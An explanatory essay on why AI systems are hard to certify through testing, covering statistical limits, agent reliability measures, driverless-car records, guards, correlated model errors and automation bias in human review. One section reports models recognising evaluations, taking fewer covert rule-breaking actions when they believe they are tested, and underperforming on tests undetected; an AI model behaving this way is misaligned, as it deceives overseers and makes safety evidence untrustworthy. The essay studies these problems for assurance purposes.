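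AI developers can run many copies of a model cheaply, and each copy can work through a test consultation far faster than a patient can talk. Butler and Finelli considered this kind of faster testing. A flight computer takes in about ten inputs a second. If a system instead received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in about 16 months. However, somebody has to decide whether each output is correct. A program can check arithmetic, but a doctor usually has to check a diagnosis. At 20 minutes a case, checking three billion test consultations would take a billion hours.

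Engineers had hoped to save time by testing a program, repairing each fault as it appeared, and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. But when Butler and Finelli projected that trend, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

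*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why progress slows down as engineers test and fix software. They find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and take longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running.

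They also worked out what a clean record implies about the future. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one and a one-in-eleven chance of running for another 10,000. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of running for another billion without a failure.

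Building several versions of a program and letting them vote does not avoid the problem. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

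These results concern the most extreme targets, and measurement can work well for more modest ones. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warned that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A hospital that could check 30,000 consultations but didn't would be missing such a chance.

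### What earlier knowledge can add

Engineers know something about a new aircraft part before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can take that knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But a strong conclusion from a short test requires a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an assessor tests a system for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, they must more or less believe that before the test starts.

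Few assessors can justify a complete prior, but they may be able to justify one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that this system fails less than once in 100,000 cases". Conservative Bayesian inference considers all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to driverless cars.

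Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most p, and the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some stricter level ε. In the most pessimistic prior, a good system is only just good enough, with a rate of ε, and a bad one is only just too bad, with a rate barely above p. That makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n clean cases, the confidence that the system meets the target is at least

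θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose a system's target is at most one error in 10,000 cases. An assessor who is already 90% sure that it meets a stricter level of one in 100,000 needs about 8,300 error-free test cases to be 95% sure that it meets the target, far fewer than the 30,000 required under the rule of three. An assessor who is only 50% sure at the start needs about 32,700, so the prior belief doesn't reduce the testing needed.

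Prior knowledge about an autonomous vehicle's safety could greatly reduce the road testing it needs. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that road testing alone needs an infeasible number of miles, and that prior knowledge helps most when a car's design already gives strong reason to expect safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could reduce the mileage to a feasible level.

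It is hard to justify the 90% for a language model. One possible justification is the maker's record. If a company's method has produced n successful products and no failures, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. But this calculation assumes that each earlier product really met the target, which few AI companies could demonstrate, and that the new product is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure the similarity of two programs, and it is even less clear how similar two generations of a language model are.

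The other source is an understanding of how the system works, which engineers have for a flight computer but not for a model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers of learned systems have to rely on random testing, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and robustness checks, all of which give very low confidence. An assessor who uses one batch of such tests to justify a prior and another to update it is still relying on testing alone.

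### What the rule of three assumes

The formula 3/n is only as good as its assumptions, which suit a pressure switch better than a language model.

The test cases must resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to calculate its reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Passing every test on tidy, typed case histories is therefore weak evidence that a system will be reliable on a ward where nurses dictate half-sentences. The best remedy is to test it on a random sample of the hospital's own past cases, though even that sample won't reflect how staff will change their questions once they get used to the system.

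The formula also needs independent cases. Suppose a tester writes 300 patient histories and has a program reword each one 100 times, making 30,000 cases. If the model understands a history, it will probably handle most of the rewordings too, so the extra cases add little. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for such clusters:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ measures how strongly results within a cluster agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 cases provide about as much evidence as 600 independent ones. A clean result would then support a claim of one error in 200 rather than one in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem, so an assessor can account for uncertainty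 about whether one failure makes the next more likely.

Finally, the product must stay the same. A hospital that checks 100 cases a day needs 300 days to reach 30,000, and by then the maker may well have replaced the model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time. Engineers who repair ordinary software can at least see which lines they changed, but retraining a model to correct one bad answer may alter billions of weights. The earlier test results then lose much of their value, even if the model seems almost the same.

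### When a model can tell that it is under test

Unlike a pressure switch, a language model might behave better when it is being tested, because tests often look different from real work. The cases may be unusually neat, the companies may have invented names, and the opportunities to misbehave may be too convenient to be realistic. If a model behaves differently when it detects such signs, a clean record gives an upper bound on its failure rate in tests, but not in real work.

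In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they act on it.

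OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evidence in 2025 that models sometimes behave differently when they believe they are being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

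Newer models have not removed the problem, since GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests undetected when OpenAI's testers pushed it to.

More test cases don't help if a model can recognise that they are artificial, since a model that recognises 1,000 of them will probably recognise a million. Testers can make their cases more realistic, for example by replaying real records, and operators can check a random sample of the model's work in service. Sampling real work is more reliable, but it finds failures only after they have affected someone. The problem is much smaller for a narrow system such as a scan reader, which receives no information that would distinguish a trial from normal use.

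### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Most published tests run an agent once on each task and report the percentage of successes. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this figure omits most of what safety engineers mean by reliability. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

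The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made a fifth of the tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. The team used these runs to calculate twelve measures along four dimensions.

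| Dimension | Measures | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does it behave the same way each time? | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost | Same outcome: low for all models. Agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Success after tool failures; after changes of format; after rewording | Most models coped with failures and new formats; rewording hurt some of them badly |
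| Predictability: does it know when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; a score that combines the two | Calibration improved; discrimination improved on airline tasks but not on GAIA |
| Safety: how bad are its failures? | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity when it breaks one | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. If an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence after every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. A hospital that planned to have staff check only the cases an agent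 was unsure about would need good discrimination, which is one of the things that have improved least.

The team averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into one score. It left safety out because an average could hide catastrophic damage by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks, but the reliability score rose only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust than small ones but often no more consistent, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways.

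The rise was slow partly because most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with tool failures and format changes, which left little room to improve. Consistency had plenty of room to improve but stayed low. An airline agent that approves the same refund on three runs out of five gets a consistency score of only 0.04 out of 1 for that task. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success at each attempt will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

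Rabanser and colleagues argue that it matters whether AI agents' failures are predictable, because current agents are far from perfect. They are replying to the objection that reliability needs no separate attention because it will improve as models do, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They accept this for perfect agents. They also concede that consistency is sometimes undesirable, as in a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time.

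The study has limits that its designers mostly acknowledge. It covers only two kinds of task, with one surrounding program for each. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether agents had broken the rules. Where possible, the team set models to pick the most likely token every time, which probably made them look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The main weakness of the safety results is the small sample. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 conversations, so by the rule of three, an agent that broke no rules in the test could still break one in up to 2.3% of conversations. The true limit is higher because the five runs of a task are not independent.

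The twelve measures are therefore better at finding weaknesses than at establishing safety. An operator can use them to reject an agent that gives different answers to the same question before spending money on a larger trial. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to real work, with higher minimums when nobody reviews its output.

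### Driverless cars

The case for trusting an AI system on its track record is strongest for driverless cars. They do one job, companies count the miles they drive, and they can be compared with human drivers on the same roads.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated how many miles such a record needs. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. The last column of the table assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

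| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

No real fleet drives millions of miles without a crash, so companies compare crash rates instead, which takes more miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

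Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has the largest published record of driving without anyone at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers its driving in four American cities up to January 2025. The Waymo crash data come from reports the company must file with the federal road-safety regulator. The human data come from police records in the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes and for where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

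Differences this large are hard to explain away, but the comparison has weaknesses. Waymo's staff did the analysis, though the underlying crash reports are public. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars without modern brakes, so a sober person in a new car would compare better with Waymo. Waymo also chooses where it operates, and its cars can ask remote staff for advice. The serious-injury figure is based on only a handful of crashes.

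The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a one-in-four chance of none. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for this reason that it is too early to claim that the cars save lives.

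Those miles also come from many versions of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires that the miles behind a reliability claim come from the version in use. Zhao and colleagues studied this problem using 51 months of Waymo's earlier tests, in which human drivers took over when necessary and the company kept updating the software. They found that models of how software improves, once corrected for past errors, could help a company plan its testing. Treating the total mileage as evidence about today's car requires assuming that no update made it worse.

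### What averages hide

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an odd angle. The software had misjudged which way the truck would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Nobody was hurt, and the crashes barely changed the company's average crash rate. But every Waymo car on the road had the same fault, whereas two human drivers would be very unlikely to misjudge the same truck in the same way. The company updated the software and recalled 444 vehicles.

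Two years later, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The problem did not show up in injury statistics, since no child had been hurt. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation, and there were so many requests at once that cars stood waiting in junctions. Waymo suspended its service. A million miles of normal driving would not have revealed this problem, because it arose only when many cars needed help at the same time.

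So far such faults have mostly caused inconvenience and minor damage, and Waymo has quickly repaired the whole fleet. But the average would be a poor guide if a shared fault were rare and deadly. Suppose a fleet halves the usual number of deaths for ten years, and then a bad update kills 500 people in an afternoon. The fleet's record before the update would have been accurate and looked excellent, but it would not have revealed this risk.

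### How many failures a test can afford

The rule of three also implies that a system whose true failure rate is exactly at the permitted limit will fail three times on average during a real-world test long enough to establish that limit. For cars, that means three deaths in 275 million miles, about as many as human drivers would cause over the same distance. Society can accept such a trial, particularly if the company has good reason to expect fewer deaths.

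This approach works well for frequent, moderate harms. An AI scribe that makes about one major fabrication per five notes would produce about 80 in 400 notes, enough to estimate the rate to within about a quarter of its true value, and doctors can correct the notes before they do harm. A legal research tool or a triage assistant allows similar checks. Operators can start small, count errors over a known amount of use, compare the error rate with that of people doing the same work, and expand use if the results remain acceptable.

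No operator could test an agent that controls a power grid by waiting for three failures, because that might mean three regional blackouts. Simulation avoids the damage, but how well it measures the agent's failure rate depends on how closely the simulated grid matches the real one, including its rarest emergencies. Ten years of real operation without a disaster would not be enough evidence either. By the rule of three, that record would still be consistent with a rate of almost one disaster every three years.

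## Can a safe system be built around an unreliable model?

Engineers who can't test a part thoroughly enough can still limit the damage it does. Carmakers, for example, have long used purchased software whose quality they could not establish, known as software of uncertain pedigree. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating AI models in much the same way. In what they call the dependability perspective, people trust the system as a whole, and a weakly assured part such as a model may act only within limits that a strongly assured part enforces. Under the alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the model itself reliable through training and testing. Designers who combine the two must decide how much of the safety argument may depend on the model behaving well, whereas in a pure dependability approach none of it does.

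### Guards and safe operating regions

A guard is a simple, strongly assured component that checks or limits what a less trusted component does. With a guard in place, engineers don't have to prove that the model will behave well in every situation, because the guard only has to check the action the model is about to take.

To do this, the guard needs a safe operating region, a set of conditions within which the system can't cause the harm in question. For a reactor core, limits on flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity define this region, and a protection system can enforce them automatically.

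Nuclear plants usually have three layers of this kind. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in near the edge of the safe region while keeping the plant running, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if a reading crosses the final limit. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system is mainly there to avoid emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. If the control system strays once a week and the limitation system corrects 19 out of 20 of these errors, the plant shuts down about every 20 weeks instead of every week.

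Imagine a hospital where a model drafts prescriptions and a dose limiter checks them. The limiter is a short program with a table of drugs and their maximum doses per kilogram. For each order, it multiplies the drug's maximum by the patient's weight, taken from the ward's scales, and blocks the order if the dose exceeds the result. It also blocks the order if the weight is missing or the drug is not in the table. Suppose engineers can show that the limiter lets through at most one excessive dose in 10,000. If the model drafts an excessive dose in one order out of 1,000, at most about one order in ten million will be excessive and get through.

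The hospital does not need to know the model's error rate. If a bad update made the model draft an excessive dose every time, the limiter should still let through only about one order in 10,000. It would let through more if the model erred mainly on a drug whose entry in the table was wrong. A guard can therefore support a safety claim that still holds after the model changes, which test results usually can't.

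But the claim covers only excessive doses. The limiter will pass a dose that is too low or a normal dose of the wrong drug. If the model gets one order in 100 wrong and four-fifths of the wrong orders are within the limits, one order in 125 will still be wrong, even if the limiter works perfectly.

A guard also needs something safe to do when it intervenes. It can stop a train, but not an airliner in mid-air. It can send a blocked prescription to a pharmacist, though a patient with a severe infection can't wait long for an antibiotic.

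An agent can be guarded by a gate between it and its tools. Pan and colleagues want every action with an outside effect to pass through this gate, which the agent can't alter or switch off. They suggest specifying the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access like an untrusted account's. A simple rule that blocks any payment above 500 euros would still allow 40 payments of 490 euros to the same stranger, so they add a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. They also want the gate to check each action against the original authorisation, because in some experiments agents broke their authorisation more often as they passed work down longer chains.

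### When checking is simpler than doing

A guard works best when a result is hard to construct but simpler to check, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it. For example, a program can't try every possible monthly rota for 60 nurses, but it can confirm in a fraction of a second that nobody in a given rota works two shifts in a row and that every shift includes someone trained in intensive care. If the rota passes, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model produced it.

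Software can sometimes be checked in the same way. A model translates a customer's requirements into a formal language, a verification tool reports any errors, and the model revises the translation until the tool finds none. This makes the formal version consistent, but the tool can't check whether that version matches what the customer meant.

For many high-stakes tasks, a simple check covers only part of what could go wrong.

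| Task | What a simple check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | The payee is on the approved list and the amount matches an order | Whether the firm should have placed the order |
| Drafting a prescription | The dose is within the limit for the patient's weight | Whether the patient should have this drug |
| Writing a legal brief | Every cited case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the cases support the argument |
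| Diagnosing chest pain | Staff have done the required tests | Whether the diagnosis is right |
| Advising a tenant | The law cited is still in force | Whether the advice suits this tenant's situation |

For the last three tasks, a check that covered the right-hand column would have to do most of the task itself. Verifying a diagnosis means making another one, and a program that could do this reliably would make the original model unnecessary. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem for patients, because a lay person probably can't verify an explanation of medical advice, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out.

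General-purpose models are also harder to guard because the guard may have no information about what the output is for. If somebody asks a model to rewrite an essay, the guard can't distinguish a non-native speaker from a plagiarist.

Designers can sometimes change the task so that a safeguard can cover it. A driverless shuttle needs AI to recognise cyclists on a shared road, but not on its own fenced track. An ordinary navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a fixed block of airspace. A legal tool that returns only exact passages from a database is much easier to check than one that writes advice, though it is less useful.

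### When the guard needs AI too

A driverless car's guard can check that a planned movement won't hit anything, but only if it has accurate data on where everything is. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unidentified object, so it never correctly predicted where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem.

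A simpler guard could use separate radar and brake for anything solid. Engineers can assure it by ordinary methods, but it will brake hard for a cardboard box, and braking doesn't prevent every kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a middle layer like the reactor's limitation system, in which a second AI system with its own view of the road corrects most problems early and gently. The safety claim still depends on the simple guard. If no simple guard can cover the main dangers, as is probably true of a car in city traffic, they think this kind of design can justify only modest confidence.

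### Two checkers with a shared weakness

Where no strong guard is possible, a natural alternative is to add a second weak checker. Suppose two checkers each miss one error in 100. If their misses are independent, they both miss an error

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both, such as an ambiguous abbreviation. They then miss 0.001 of errors together for that reason, and the independent misses add 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.00108, or about one in 1,000, so a small shared weakness has made the pair roughly ten times worse.

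Adding a third checker with the same weakness hardly helps. The share of errors that every checker misses falls only from one in 925 to one in 999, whereas three independent checkers would all miss one in a million. Once a shared weakness causes most of the misses, removing it helps far more than adding another checker.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests can't establish that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. Pan and colleagues say that engineers should not multiply the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that the components fail independently.

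### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known test of independence used programs written by people. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that would decide from radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

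The students' programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and all but four succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together in about 127 cases, given their individual failure rates. They did so in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of these cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults affected more than one program, including programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Some parts of a problem seem to be hard for everyone, so separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same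 places.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the multi-version method attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The study's modest conclusion was that several versions may still be safer than one, but by less than the assumption of independence predicts. Knight and Leveson added that hardware designers look for possible common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different.

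### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies have more in common than the students' programs did, since their makers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

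Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by using other models' errors to estimate how much agreement to expect on each question. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair of models from 0 (no more shared error than expected) to 1 (the maximum). They also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing pairs of answers together, because texts with shared patterns compress better.

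The pairs with the most similar writing had an average score of 0.167, while the least similar had 0.086. So a company that wants one model to review another can roughly halve the excess of shared errors, but not eliminate it, by choosing models with the least similar writing. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning had almost no effect.

The amount of shared error also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found lower correlations, from about 0.38 to 0.65, in whether five models succeeded or failed at 500 calculation tasks. Even these are high for a safety system. If two models each fail a fraction p of tasks and their failures have a correlation r, they fail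 together at a rate of

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each fail 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both would fail on the same 1% of tasks. If their failures have a correlation of 0.38, both would fail on 4.4% of tasks, and with a correlation of 0.65, on 6.9%.

Users can spot a possible error when two models disagree, but not when both give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors also make AI judges less reliable, because a judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading marks the answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same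 company.

The Colombian results suggest a better way to use several models than voting. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong on only 1.6%. If a law firm accepted only unanimous answers and sent the other questions to a lawyer, it would accept a wrong answer to at most 1.6% of questions, compared with 9.5% if it relied on the best model alone. However, a single weak model could disagree with the others so often that many questions would go to the lawyer.

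A different kind of checker is usually better than another model at catching a model's errors. A language model may accept a false citation because it looks right, but a court database has no entry for a judgment that doesn't exist. The database can fail too, for instance by omitting an obscure court, but there is little reason for it to fail on the same citations as the model.

### The human reviewer as a component

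When software can't check a model's work, designers usually give the job to a person. An engineer would ask the same questions about this person as about any other component, such as what share of errors they miss and what makes them miss more. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people supervising automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's advice.

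Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people use an imperfect computer aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

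Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
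| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists knew they were in a study with no patients at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

An explanation from the system may not help much. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Advice from a good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Adding images that highlighted what the biased model relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy, even when the images highlighted something irrelevant.

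Professional habits can also mislead people after a system changes. In January 1989, the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 broke and smoke filled the cabin. On the earlier 737s the pilots knew, cabin air came from the right engine, so they assumed it was at fault and shut it down, although several instruments indicated that the problem was in the left. On the new version, the air came from the left engine. That engine then failed, and 47 people died near Kegworth. A reviewer who has learned where one version of a model tends to go wrong may likewise look in the wrong places after an update.

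### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

People are worse at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. After many images without a tool, people tend to give up the search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report anything.

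The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a hospital's normal screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same mammograms in a set where half of the images showed cancer.

If reviewers of AI drafts behave like Wolfe's volunteers, a better model will make them less effective. In 10,000 drafts, a model with a 10% error rate makes 1,000 errors, and a reviewer who misses 16% of them lets 160 through. If the error rate falls to 1%, there are only 100 errors, but the reviewer now misses 30% of them and lets 30 through. The better model is still safer, but the number of missed errors falls about fivefold instead of tenfold. A hospital could go wrong if it measured its reviewers while errors were common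 and removed other safeguards based on the result, because the reviewers' miss rate would almost double once errors became rare.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the system. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterward. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the fall.

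### Review that helps

Human review can be useful despite these results. Clinicians in Nairobi who could overrule an AI assistant made fewer errors, and radiologists in Sweden working with AI found more cancers. How well review works depends heavily on its design.

A good design makes errors easier to spot. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it added an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when it provided links to sources.

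A trial with law students offers similar evidence. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had students do six legal tasks with a research tool that retrieves sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both AI systems improved the quality of the work in several tasks. Students using o1-preview handed in more fabrications than students without AI, while those using the research tool handed in about the same number. The two systems differed in other ways besides source retrieval, so the trial can't show that retrieval caused the difference in fabrications.

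Reviewers can also form an opinion before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that people followed fewer wrong AI suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. People liked the most effective designs least, so a hospital that chooses software by staff satisfaction may pick a less effective design.

Planting known errors helps a manager measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If a hospital adds 200 errors to its AI drafts and reviewers catch 170, they miss about 15% of that kind of error. Planting also makes errors more common, which should keep reviewers more alert, but the hospital must make sure no planted error reaches a patient's record.

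Another approach is to send reviewers only the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built a system called CoDoC that learns from past cases when to accept an AI reading and when to ask a doctor. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two doctors, without missing more cancers, and reduced the doctors' workload by 66%. The researchers used old records, so they did not test how doctors would behave when they saw only the difficult cases.

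Selective referral depends on a good signal of which cases are doubtful. In the earlier example, the model made 100 errors in 10,000 drafts. If a signal picks out 1,000 drafts containing 80 of those errors, the reviewer should miss closer to 16% of them, because errors are more common in this smaller pile. About 13 of the 80 then get through, plus the 20 in drafts that nobody reviewed, for a total of 33. That is almost as good as reviewing every draft, which lets 30 through, and it takes a tenth of the work. If the signal is no better than chance, the pile contains only 10 errors and about 93 get through. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks mostly had confidence scores that were no better than chance.

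## How are aircraft, medical devices, cars and machinery with learned parts certified?

Regulators in several industries already decide whether products with learned parts may be used. A system that finds runways or reads photographs of the retina performs one task, so its maker can follow the usual early steps of safety engineering. Regulators find it harder to replace the later steps, in which engineers trace each safety requirement to particular lines of code.

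### Tracing a requirement through data

In conventional aircraft software, a requirement such as "warn the crew if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up" leads to a more detailed requirement, then to a few lines of code, then to tests of those lines. A reviewer can also trace any line back to the requirement it serves, and a line that serves none shouldn't be there.

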